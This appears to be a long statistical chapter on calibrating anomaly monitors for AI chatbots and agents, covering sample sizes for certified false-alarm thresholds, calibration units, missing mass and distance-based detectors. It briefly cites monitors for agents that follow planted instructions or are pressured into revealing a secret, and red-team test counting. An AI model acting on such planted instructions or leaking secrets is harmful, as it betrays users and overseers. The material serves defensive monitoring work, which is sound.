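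### Why fewer examples are not enough

Without an assumption about how normal conversations score, no method can reliably give the company a threshold with a certified 5% rate from the same 20 scores, because 20 examples can easily miss a group that makes up slightly more than 5% of normal traffic.

Suppose every normal conversation at one help desk scores below 80. A second help desk has the same traffic, except that 6% of its normal conversations are in a language the monitor handles badly, and these score 1,000. A random sample of 20 normal conversations from the second help desk has a 29% chance (0.94^20) of containing none of these. If it contains none, it looks just like a sample from the first help desk, so any method that uses only the scores will set the same threshold for both.

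If that threshold is below 1,000, the second help desk has a false alarm rate of at least 6%. A method that always gives the first help desk a threshold below 1,000 will therefore exceed the 5% target for at least 29% of companies like the second, although 95% confidence allows this for only 5%. Setting the threshold at 1,000 doesn't solve this, because the unusual conversations could score 2,000 instead. The method would have to set a threshold that no score could exceed, and the monitor would then never raise an alarm.

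The same argument works for a hidden group of any size above 5%. If the group is just over 5%, a sample of 58 misses it about 5.1% of the time, which is too often. A sample of 59 misses it 4.8% of the time, so the argument no longer applies. The tolerance limit at the top score also needs exactly 59 examples, so it can't be improved on.

Thai and Nguyen prove a formal version for upper bounds on an error rate. Suppose a method has seen n items without an error and reports that the true rate is at most u. If u is lower than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the true rate could be some q between the two. At that rate, the probability of seeing n items without an error is (1 − q)^n, which is more than 5%. Whenever this happened, the method would report u, which is below q, so it would be wrong too often to have 95% confidence.

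The proof covers methods that meet four conditions:

- They use only the observed losses, which are numbers from 0 to 1, such as 1 for a false alarm and 0 for none.
- The losses are independent and come from a single source.
- The stated confidence holds for every possible distribution of losses.
- The same data always give the same result.

The last condition excludes methods that involve a random draw. With 20 examples, a company could use its top score as the threshold with probability 14% and otherwise switch off the alarm. Using the top score gives a 36% chance of a false alarm rate above 5%, and 14% of 36% is 5%, so this method would technically have 95% confidence. But it would leave most companies that used it without a working monitor.

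Relaxing the other conditions is more useful. If the company knew that its scores followed a bell curve, or had reliable information from similar deployments, it could certify a threshold with fewer examples. The certificate would depend on that knowledge, which 20 conversations are too few to check. In particular, they can't show whether the highest scores, which the false alarm rate depends on, follow the assumed curve.

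### A looser bound

Some methods need many more examples than the minimum because they rely on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average. If a sample of n items contains no errors, Hoeffding's 95% upper bound on the error rate is √(ln 20 / 2n). To bring the bound down to α, the deployer needs:

n ≥ ln 20 / (2α²) ≈ 1.5/α²

The exact count grows in proportion to 1/α, while the count from Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of 1/α. For a 20% target, the exact count is 14 examples and Hoeffding's is 38. The counts are 29 and 150 at 10%, 59 and 600 at 5%, and 299 and almost 15,000 at 1%. Hoeffding's count is larger because the inequality allows for the widest possible spread of outcomes, and yes-or-no outcomes vary much less when one of them is rare.

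Thai and Nguyen give higher Hoeffding figures (60, 240 and 958) because they divide the 5% chance of error among six simultaneous claims. This division also raises the minimum to 22, 46 and 94.

Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when each unit gives a fraction instead of a yes or no, because binomial counting doesn't apply to fractions. For example, a deployer might treat each customer as one unit and record the share of that customer's conversations that raised an alarm.

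### From telephone equipment to nuclear reactors

Tolerance limits came out of manufacturing. According to the biographical entry *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), the statistician Samuel Wilks developed the theory in 1941 to meet a need described by Walter Shewhart, who had founded statistical quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Wilks showed that two values from a sorted sample, such as the lowest and the highest, can serve as limits that contain at least a specified share of all production with a stated probability. The result holds for any continuous distribution, so manufacturers could use it even when they could not assume that their measurements followed a bell curve.

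Wilks extended the theory in 1942 to one-sided limits, the kind a monitor needs. He also worked out the probability that a given share of a second, finite sample falls within the limits. This is the same problem as making the guarantee about the next 100 items.

Nuclear engineers now routinely use the number 59. They simulate accidents on a computer to check that a reactor would withstand them. Because they don't know the exact value of every input, they run each simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs and record a safety quantity, such as the peak fuel temperature. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, describes "95/95" as the standard level, meaning a limit that covers 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. The highest of 59 results meets this standard, as do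 the second-highest of 93 and the third-highest of 124.

*Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. But the highest of 59 results can be far above the true 95th percentile. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tested the formula on problems with known answers. In one, the true 95th percentile was 1.645, and the estimate from 59 runs was 2.313, about 41% too high. An overestimate gives a reactor a safety margin, but a monitor whose threshold is too high will miss more harmful conversations.

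The engineers also have an advantage over a deployer because they draw the inputs with a random number generator, which makes their 59 runs independent. A deployer has to use whatever conversations its customers write, and several may come from the same person or concern the same fault.

### Why medical laboratories use 120 people, and sometimes 20

Medical laboratories also have to define normal results from healthy examples alone. The reference interval printed beside a patient's blood test result usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people. *Normal Laboratory Reference Intervals among Healthy Adults*, a study in Botswana, cites the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute's recommendation to test at least 120 people if the laboratory makes no assumption about the distribution. If men and women have different normal values, the laboratory needs 120 of each.

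The number is about twice 59 mainly because the interval has two ends. Only 2.5% of healthy people should fall above it and 2.5% below it, so each end must be more extreme than a 5% limit. Laboratories also report the uncertainty of each end. *A preliminary study on the reference intervals of serum tumor marker*, which follows the same institute's guideline, calculates a 90% confidence interval for each limit, leaving 5% on either side. For the highest value in the sample to lie above the true upper limit with 95% confidence, 0.975^n must be at most 5%, which requires 119 people. The round number 120 probably comes from this calculation.

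The reference interval has no such guarantee. With 120 people, laboratories usually take the third-highest value as their estimate of the upper limit. About 42% of laboratories that did this would set a limit that more than 2.5% of healthy people exceed. This procedure gives an estimate with a known margin of error, not a certified maximum like the one from the 59 examples.

Many laboratories take their reference interval from the test's manufacturer and only check that it suits local patients. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* distinguishes this easier task, which takes 20 healthy people, from establishing a new interval. *Performance Verification of High Sensitivity Analyzer for TAT, PIC, TM, and t-PAIC* gives the full procedure. The laboratory accepts the interval if no more than two of the 20 people have results outside it. Otherwise it tests another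 20, and if three or more of those have results outside the interval, it establishes its own.

The check detects only large errors. A correct interval, with 5% of healthy people outside it, passes 99% of the time. An interval with 10% outside still passes 90% of the time, and one with 20% outside passes 37% of the time.

The help-desk company could use its 20 conversations in the same way if the vendor supplied a threshold along with the scoring rule. Two or fewer alarms would suggest that the threshold is not badly wrong for its customers. To be 95% confident that the threshold flags at most 5% of normal conversations, the company would need 59 conversations with no alarms, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two.

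## What counts as one example

If the company counted messages instead of conversations, it would reach 59 examples much sooner but overstate its evidence. Suppose its monitor scored each message in ten conversations of 20 messages each, giving 200 scores. If those scores were independent, they could certify a false alarm rate of at most 1.5%. But only ten customers wrote the messages, so they provide far less evidence than messages from 200 separate customers would.

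The calibration unit is whatever counts as one independent example. It may be a message, a session (one conversation or one agent run from start to finish), a task type or a customer. The right choice depends on which examples resemble each other and on what the company wants to promise.

### Why messages from one session are not independent

The rule that gives the number 59 multiplies together each example's chance of missing the top 5% of scores. This is correct only if knowing one score doesn't help predict the next.

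Messages in a session share a customer, a topic and a language. Suppose 5% of customers write in a language the monitor handles badly, so all their messages score high, and nobody else's do. A sample of 200 messages from 200 customers would almost certainly include some of those high-scoring messages, but 200 messages from ten customers would have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including none. The company could then set a threshold that flags 5% of all messages while believing it had certified a rate of 1.5%.

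The steps of an agent run depend on each other even more directly, because the agent reads its earlier steps before taking the next one. One odd web page near the start can raise every later score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability fails across steps that depend on the run's history.

Prompts from one template are also poor substitutes for separate examples. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. A model that gets one question right usually gets the others from that rule right too, so some 5,200 questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. The benchmark measures correct answers rather than anomaly scores, but prompts that share most of their wording probably have similar anomaly scores too.

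### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. Here the estimate is the share of normal messages above the threshold. If the groups are equal in size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The group size m is the number of messages in each session. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) defines the within-group correlation ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between sessions. The formula comes from adding up pairs of messages. Each message shares its session with m − 1 others, and each pairing adds ρ times the variance of a single message.

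Dividing the number of messages n by the design effect gives the effective n, the number of independent messages that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 200 messages from ten sessions of 20, with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The effective n is 200/6.7, or about 30. The same number of messages is worth much more if it comes from more sessions:

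| Within-group correlation ρ | Effective n, 10 sessions of 20 | Effective n, 100 sessions of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 103 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 182 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 154 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

In the last row, all the messages in a session give the same result, so only the number of sessions matters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same extreme case in medical surveys: if all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no reason to measure more than one of them.

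Longer sessions help very little, because a session of any length counts as at most 1/ρ independent messages, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. If the ten sessions had 200 messages each, the effective n would rise only from 30 to 33. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives this limit for language models that rate the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

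The company can't look up its own ρ, because the values vary too much between settings. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most lie between 0 and 0.20. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which collected 20 language-model answers to each of 120 prompts, found 0.258 for its main outcome, so its 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. Even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a test with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation of 0.001 nearly doubled the variance, and for one pair the design effect was 31.5.

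### Effective n is not a count

The company can't use an effective n of 30 in the rule for certifying a threshold. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the design effect describes variance, so using the effective n in a binomial formula gives only a rough approximation.

Two invented help desks both have a false alarm rate of 9.5% per message and a ρ of 0.3. At the first, 26% of sessions are unusual, and 37% of the messages in those sessions score above the threshold, while no messages in other sessions do. At the second, the false alarm rate varies smoothly from session to session, following a Beta distribution. The chance that ten sessions of 20 messages contain no false alarm is about 5% at the first help desk and 0.4% at the second. The approximation treats those 200 messages as about 30 independent ones, which would give 5%, so it works for the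 first help desk and is far too cautious for the second.

The company would also have to estimate ρ from only ten sessions. *Resolution Diagnostics* cautions that its own estimates are uncertain even with 14 groups. Effective n is therefore useful for planning how to collect examples, but a certificate requires a method that accounts for the grouping directly.

One such method is to pick one message at random from each session and discard the rest. *Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, calls this "subsampling once". If the sessions are independent, ten sessions give ten independent examples, and the lowest false-alarm rate that ten examples can certify is 26%. The method gives every session equal weight, so the certified rate is for a random message from a random session. If long sessions have a higher false-alarm rate than short ones, the rate across all messages will be higher.

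Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the messages but divide each session's weight equally among its messages. Their guarantee holds on average for a message from a new session. It still depends on the number of sessions. A monitor with a 5% target needs at least 19 sessions before it can raise any alarm, however many messages each session contains.

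### The promise determines the unit

A company that promises its staff few interruptions cares about how many sessions they have to review, not how many messages the monitor flags. If any message can raise an alarm, a low rate per message can become a high rate per session. With a 5% rate per message and n independent messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^n

If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of normal messages, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in a session of ten messages and 64% in a session of 20. With 10,000 sessions of 20 messages each day, about 6,400 sessions would raise a false alarm. But messages from the same session are not independent, so the actual number could be anywhere from 500, if every message in those sessions is wrongly flagged, to 10,000, if each session has one false alarm. Gao concludes that the rate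 per session can't be determined from the rate per message alone.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found this problem in a monitor for agents that other agents pressure into revealing a secret. The threshold flagged 5% of the agent's ordinary calls to its language model, but one run contains many calls, so stopping the agent at any alarm would have ended most of the harmless runs.

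To control the rate per session, the company should give each calibration session a single score, the highest of its message scores, and set the threshold from those. Certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence always takes at least 59 units, but the unit changes with the promise:

| Promise: at most 5% of ... | One calibration example | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| messages, with every session weighted equally | one random message from a session | 59 sessions |
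| sessions raise an alarm | the highest score in a session | 59 sessions |
| task types raise an alarm in ten attempts | the highest score in ten attempts at one task type | 59 task types |
| customers raise an alarm in a month | one customer's highest score in a month | 59 customers |

The first two rows apply to independent sessions. If customers return often and each customer's sessions are similar, the company should take one session per customer.

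In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated a monitor on whole outputs. The monitor checks an answer or conversation step by step and raises an alarm at the first step that looks unsafe. A safe output counts as one false alarm if any of its steps triggers the alarm. In tests on mathematical solutions and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful replies, the false alarm rates stayed within their targets. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for agents that use tools. The guarantee requires whole runs to be exchangeable, but the actions within a run may depend on each other in any way.

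A published result can be hard to use if it mixes two units. Kaur discusses a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which matters more to users, is unknown.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to people who test a model by attacking it. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. The help desk's five harmful conversations would likewise be closer to one example than five if a single employee had written them all by refining one trick.

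### Four monitors with different units

Gao's study of four datasets is largely about choosing the unit. The calibration units are cases where the event the monitor predicts did not happen, so any alarm would be false. The rates below are for the main monitor that reads a model's activations, with thresholds set at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | What the monitor predicts | One unit | Calibration units | False alarms at 5% target | False alarms at 10% target |
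|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A request has high stakes | One request | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | One request | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | An agent will follow planted instructions | One case, attempted ten times | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | An agent will fail a task in a web application | One task template | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

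Gao tests whether there are enough independent units to certify each threshold ("identifiability"), whether the threshold catches enough of the events ("separability"), and whether its false alarm rate holds on new data ("transport").

ST-WebAgentBench failed the first test because it had only 23 templates, while a 10% target required 29 and a 5% target required 59. The lowest rate that could be certified with 23 templates was 12.2%. Counting individual actions would have hidden the problem. The separate test set had 2,237 scored actions from 173 runs, but only 28 templates with a safe run. Gao left the alarm off and did not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

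The first two datasets had enough units, but their monitors missed too many events. Gao had required at least 80% detection. At the 5% target, even the best monitors, which combined activations with text, caught only 64% of high-stakes requests and 72% of refusals. At the 10% target, they caught 74% and 78%. More calibration examples might allow a slightly lower threshold, but they can't reduce the overlap between the two groups' scores.

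AgentDojo failed the third test. The threshold for the 10% target was the fifth-highest of 100 scores, which gave a 95% confidence bound of 8.92% on the false-alarm rate. On new data, 14 of 75 safe cases (18.67%) raised an alarm. If the calibration and test cases were independent draws from one source, 14 or more alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time. Gao concludes that the two sets differed, but it may instead be that the cases were not fully independent. They come from four groups of tasks, and at the 5% target the alarms clustered in one group. If cases in a group tend to raise alarms together, the chance of 14 or more alarms is higher than 0.17%.

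The unit also affected how well the monitor seemed to work. Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results for agents that get fewer attempts at each case, setting a new threshold for each number of attempts. At the 5% target, a monitor that reads only text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases when the agent had one attempt, but 2 of 38 when it had ten. These numbers are small, but a company whose agent tries each task once shouldn't rely on the ten-attempt result.

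### Time windows and whole trajectories

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compared two ways of calibrating the same monitor. The monitor protects a language-model agent that schedules maintenance for machines, including simulated jet engines. A separate model predicts each engine's remaining life from a window of 30 operating cycles. Remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor compares each prediction with the engine's recent history and sends the prediction to a person if it breaks this pattern by too much.

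Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. The monitor's decisions also link them, because when it rejects a window, it leaves that prediction out of the engine's history. If the prediction really has shifted, the monitor then judges the next windows against an outdated history and may reject them too.

Setting the threshold from single windows ignores both links. With a 5% target and a history of five predictions, the monitor rejected 14.0% of normal windows. For one engine in ten, it rejected about a third or more.

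For the second method, the researchers ran the complete monitor over each calibration engine's whole record, or trajectory, and noted the share of windows it rejected. They then raised the threshold until these shares met the target, with one extra engine counted as a total failure:

(sum of the m shares + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 5%

This reduced the rejected windows to 3.4%. The results for longer histories were:

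| Predictions in the history | Normal windows rejected, threshold from windows | Normal windows rejected, threshold from trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

With 30 predictions, the simpler method already met the target. A single rejected window probably matters less when the history is long.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. The first method used ten engines, while the second adjusted its thresholds with 50 engines from the same set as the test engines. Some of the improvement may come from using more engines and from their greater similarity to the test engines. More windows alone would still not solve the problem of feedback between rejected windows.

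The guarantee here applies to windows, but each engine counts as one calibration example. The formula requires at least 19 engines for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With only 50 engines, the method never raised an alarm at the 1% target. A third dataset, from a compressor on the Porto metro, contained only two trajectories, too few to use the method. The guarantee also holds only on average across engines.

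### One customer, thousands of near-identical requests

Suppose the help-desk company has a single business customer, a parcel firm. The firm's software repeatedly sends the chatbot the same question, changing only the tracking number. The help-desk company has 5,000 of these requests, all harmless. They count as 5,000 examples or as one, depending on the promise.

If the promise covers only this firm's requests, and the software keeps producing them independently in the same way, each request is a separate example. The requests are similar but still independent, because once we know that a request comes from the parcel firm, the score for one tracking number doesn't help to predict the score for the next. We could then use the 5,000 requests to certify a false alarm rate of 0.06%.

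If the promise covers the company's next business customer, the parcel firm counts as one example. One example can certify only that the false alarm rate is at most 95%, and another million requests from the same firm would not lower that bound. Anglin makes the same distinction for text classifiers, where the analyst has to ask whether the classifier will be applied to new people or only to people already in the sample. Evidence from other companies' customers might help, but the 5,000 requests can't show how closely the next customer will resemble those customers.

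In practice, even for the narrower promise, one example may have to be something larger than a single request. Suppose the company sends its requests in nightly batches and sometimes rewords the question. All the requests in a batch use the same wording and get nearly the same score, so 5,000 requests from ten nights provide little more information than ten examples. The scores lie in a narrow band, with the threshold near its upper edge. A harmless change of wording could push a whole batch over the threshold, so the company might have no false alarms for weeks and then 500 in one night.

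The company can check for this by comparing scores from different nights. If scores differ more between nights than within a night, the company should treat each night as one example. But if the firm rewords its question on one night in 20, there is a 60% chance that a sample of ten nights will include no such change, and the requests would then look independent.

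## How many examples it takes to learn what normal looks like

The help-desk company bought its scoring rule from a vendor, so it needed its 20 conversations only to set a threshold. A company that learns its own rule also needs examples to learn it from. Those examples have to cover the different things customers ask about, and there have to be enough of them to estimate how much normal conversations vary.

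### Uses that the sample misses

If a harmless use makes up a share p of traffic, the chance that n independent conversations include none of it is:

(1 − p)^n

A sample of 20 conversations therefore has a 36% chance of missing a use that makes up 5% of conversations, and an 82% chance of missing one that makes up 1%. When a missed use turns up after launch, it resembles none of the examples and may well score high. This is probably why Feng and colleagues' combined monitor flagged Swahili conversations until the researchers added 20 of them to the normal examples.

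A sample needs 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of including a use that makes up 5% of traffic, and 299 for a use that makes up 1%. Certifying a threshold takes the same number of conversations, because both calculations depend on the chance that a sample misses a small share of traffic.

A company may miss many uses at once, and their combined share of traffic matters more than any one of them. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, define the missing mass as the total probability of everything that a sample did not include, whether the sample is of fish in a pond or words in a language. Its average is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all uses. If all uses are equally common, it works out as follows:

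| Number of equally common uses | Average missing mass, 20 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | under 0.01% | about 0 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.6% | about 0 |
| 100 | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 37% |

If all uses were equally common, the company would need about three times as many examples as there are uses to bring the missing mass down to 5%. Real traffic is less even, with a few common uses and many rare ones. With n examples, uses that each make up about 1/(n + 1) of traffic add the most to the missing mass, because a sample usually includes the more common uses and the rarer ones bring little traffic. With 20 examples, a single use adds at most 1.8 percentage points on average, so a large missing mass must come from many uses.

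### Estimating the unseen share

The company doesn't know how many uses there are, but it can estimate the missing mass from the sample itself. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of examples that are the only one of their kind:

estimated missing mass = number of kinds seen exactly once / n

According to Berend and Kontorovich, Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. I. J. Good published it in 1953.

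To see why it works, we can treat each example in turn as if it arrived last. It would have been new only if no other example was of the same kind. The share of examples that are the only one of their kind therefore estimates how often one more conversation would bring something new. The average of this share equals the average missing mass for a sample of n − 1 rather than n, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the estimate to study invented facts, notes that the two averages are very close.

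Of the company's 20 conversations, only the one with the error log shares its topic with no other, so the estimate is 1/20, or 5%. At that rate, about 500 conversations a day would be of a kind that the trial never included. The estimate depends on how staff sort the conversations. If they separated late parcels from lost ones, more conversations would probably be the only one on their topic, and the estimate would rise.

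The Good–Turing estimate is also very rough for small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that its worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n for n examples. With 20 examples, that means a typical error of about 17 percentage points in the worst case, and no estimator could reduce this below about 11. With 1,000 examples, the Good–Turing error falls to 2.5 points.

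Even a small error in percentage points can be a large error in proportion. If the customer with the error log had written a week later, the other 19 conversations would have given an estimate of zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that unseen kinds have zero probability. It adds that, without assumptions about the source, no estimator is guaranteed to get the ratio right, even with unlimited data. A high estimate suggests that a company needs more examples, but a low one from 20 conversations doesn't show that it has enough.

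Conversations don't always fall into clear kinds. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces kinds with distances and counts the examples that are farther than some distance r from all the others. This applies to a nearest-neighbor detector, which scores an item by its distance from the most similar normal example. If the detector flags items that score above r, its actual false alarm rate is the share of normal traffic farther than r from every example. So if two of the company's 20 conversations are farther than r from all the rest, the estimated rate is 10%.

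### The smallest region that holds normal behavior

Many scoring rules treat each item as a point, with one coordinate for each feature. The monitor then draws a region around normal behavior and flags whatever lies outside. The ideal region is the smallest one that still holds a share 1 − α of normal items, since any extra space is room for harmful items to go unnoticed. Statisticians call it a minimum-volume set:

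the set G with the least volume among all sets where P(G) ≥ 1 − α

Here P(G) is the share of normal items that fall in G. If the features follow a bell curve in several dimensions, the set is an ellipsoid.

In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) proposed the one-class support vector machine, a practical method for the closely related problem of finding a "simple" region that a new normal item falls outside with a probability chosen in advance. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, Scott and Nowak (2006) noted that nobody knew how close such efficient methods came to the smallest region. They gave the first guarantees for a finite number of examples, but their methods are practical only with few features.

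Their analysis tracks two errors. A region with too much volume lets harmful items through, and one that holds too little of normal traffic causes false alarms. Suppose a detector cuts each of d features into ten intervals and can build its region from any of the 10^d resulting cells. It wants a region that holds 95% of normal items and will accept 90%. From Scott and Nowak's bound, these numbers of examples are enough for 95% confidence:

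| Features | Cells | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8,500 |
| 2 | 100 | 58,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 557,000 |

Fewer examples may be enough, because the bound holds for every possible distribution. But the number of cells grows tenfold with each added feature, and the bound grows almost as fast.

Scott and Nowak do better with decision trees that divide space into boxes only where the boundary requires it. If the boundary is not too rough and normal items are not packed too densely anywhere, the total error shrinks at about this rate:

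error ∝ (log n / n)^(1/d)

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error with d features takes 2^d times as many examples. This is four times as many with two features, about 1,000 times with ten and about a million times with 20. If normal items are spread evenly along some features, those features don't count toward the exponent, and no one has to identify them in advance.

If a monitor learns a badly shaped region of normal behavior, setting the threshold on new examples can correct its false alarm rate, but the monitor will still miss harmful items.

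Detectors often work better in practice than these rates suggest. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (2016). They agree that the number of examples needed to estimate the full density of normal items grows exponentially with the number of features. But many detectors only check whether an item fits a pattern that few normal items fit, such as "more than 2,000 words long and sent at night", and the frequency of a simple pattern is much easier to estimate.

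In their theorem, the number of examples grows with the complexity of the patterns, measured by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that a family of shapes can divide in every possible way. With 20 features, the VC dimension is 21 for half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary), 40 for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and at most 230 for ellipsoids. It grows in proportion to the number of features for half-spaces and boxes, and to the square of that number for ellipsoids.

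The theorem is not useful for choosing a sample size. For boxes in 20 features and a tolerance of 0.05 in the estimated frequencies, the constants in the proof give about 48 million examples even in the most favorable case, while Siddiqui and colleagues needed about 1,000 in their experiments.

### Measuring distance with too few examples

The Mahalanobis distance draws an ellipsoid. The squared distance of an item x is:

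D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here m is the average of the normal examples and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. With 20 features, the company has to estimate 20 averages and 210 distinct entries of the matrix, or 230 numbers in all.

Suppose the features follow a bell curve and the company knows m and S exactly. Normal items then have an average squared distance of 20, and 5% of them exceed 31.4. Statistics textbooks give this cutoff. With estimated values, the same cutoff flags far more:

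| Examples | Average D² of the fitted examples | Average D² of new normal items | New normal items above 31.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 | 75 | 90% |
| 50 | 20 | 36 | 55% |
| 100 | 20 | 26 | 23% |
| 200 | 20 | 22 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 6% |

With 50 examples, a company that gets 10,000 normal conversations a day would have about 5,500 false alarms instead of 500. It would see no sign of this in the examples, since on average fewer than 1% of them exceed 31.4.

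The fitted examples have low scores because they helped to determine m and S. In a space with 20 dimensions, 50 points will always lie close together in some directions by chance. Even a small departure in those directions adds a lot to the distance, and new items vary there by the normal amount, so they score higher. For n examples, the average score is 20(n − 1)/n for the fitted examples and 20(n² − 1)/(n(n − 22)) for new items, where the second formula requires n to be more than 22.

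With 20 examples, the distance can't be calculated. After subtracting the average, 20 points span at most 19 dimensions, so they have no spread in at least one direction, and the formula would divide by zero. With 21 examples, the calculation works, but the company learns nothing about those examples from it, because they all have a squared distance of 19.05, whatever the data.

Language models make the problem worse because their activations have thousands of features. Chen and colleagues work with up to 4,096 features. When they use the Mahalanobis distance, they add a small constant to the diagonal of S before inverting it. This makes the distance usable with any number of examples, but the textbook cutoff no longer applies.

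If the features follow a bell curve, the threshold can be corrected exactly. For 50 examples, it should be about 64 instead of 31.4. A company that can't rely on the bell curve has to set its threshold from held-out examples, whose scores already include the extra distance. With the higher threshold, a harmful item has to be much farther from normal to raise an alarm, so a poor estimate of S leads to missed detections.

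### Using the same examples twice

Setting examples aside causes problems when there are only 50. If the company fits the distance on 30 and keeps 20 for the threshold, the average squared distance of new items rises from 36 to 75. With 20 calibration scores, a conformal p-value also can't fall below 4.8%.

Leave-one-out calibration, which Min and colleagues used for their monitor, avoids the split. The company scores each of its 50 examples with a rule fitted on the other 49. It then fits the rule on all 50 and ranks each new conversation's score among those 50 scores. The smallest possible p-value is now 1/51, or 2.0%.

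In *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) compare this method with two that need less computation. A cross-conformal detector divides the examples into groups, often ten, and leaves out one group at a time, so it needs only one fit per group. A bootstrap detector fits many rules on random samples drawn with replacement and scores each example using only the rules whose samples did not include it.

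All three also have a more careful form that keeps every fitted rule. To compare a new conversation with example 7, it scores both with a rule fitted without example 7. This removes the mismatch that arises when the full rule scores the new conversation but slightly weaker rules score the examples.

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested the methods on eight public datasets, with half of the normal examples for fitting and calibration. They set a 10% target for the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false, rather than for the share of normal items flagged. With a nearest-neighbor detector, leave-one-out calibration caught many more anomalies on the four smallest datasets, three of breast-tumor measurements and one of radar signals:

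| Dataset | Total items | Anomalies caught, one split | Anomalies caught, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 223 | 7% | 60% |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 1% | 28% |
| WDBC | 367 | 38% | 77% |
| Breast | 683 | 35% | 77% |

The average false discovery rate stayed below 10% in all of these tests. Much of the gain probably comes from having more scores, since a single split leaves too few for even an extreme item to get a small p-value. On a dataset of 6,435 satellite measurements, reusing examples only raised detection from 35% to 36% or 37%.

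Reuse doesn't help a detector that ranks poorly. With an isolation forest, detection on the radar data was below 4% for every method.

Hennhöfer and Preisach call the resulting p-values heuristic approximations and claim no finite-sample guarantee. The left-out scores come from rules that share most of their examples, so the scores are neither independent nor exchangeable with the score of a new item. In one test, the simpler bootstrap version had a false discovery rate of 18.9% instead of the intended 10%, while the version that kept every rule had a rate of 7.6%. A company can use these methods to get a reasonable threshold from a small set of examples, but the example counts for a certified threshold don't apply to these scores.

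The company also has to repeat every step that learns from the examples, including any choice of features, not only the last stage, as Min and colleagues did.

### What 206,000 safe examples could and couldn't do

Chen and colleagues tested how well one-class detectors rank unsafe items above safe ones when safe examples are plentiful. For each of six language models, they fitted each detector on 80% of roughly 206,000 safe examples from 12 sources, then tested it on the rest and about 314,000 unsafe items. The best one-class method for each model had an AUROC between 0.794 and 0.942. A supervised probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples, reached between 0.972 and 0.993. The smallest model had the lowest one-class result by far, so the quality of its activations seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

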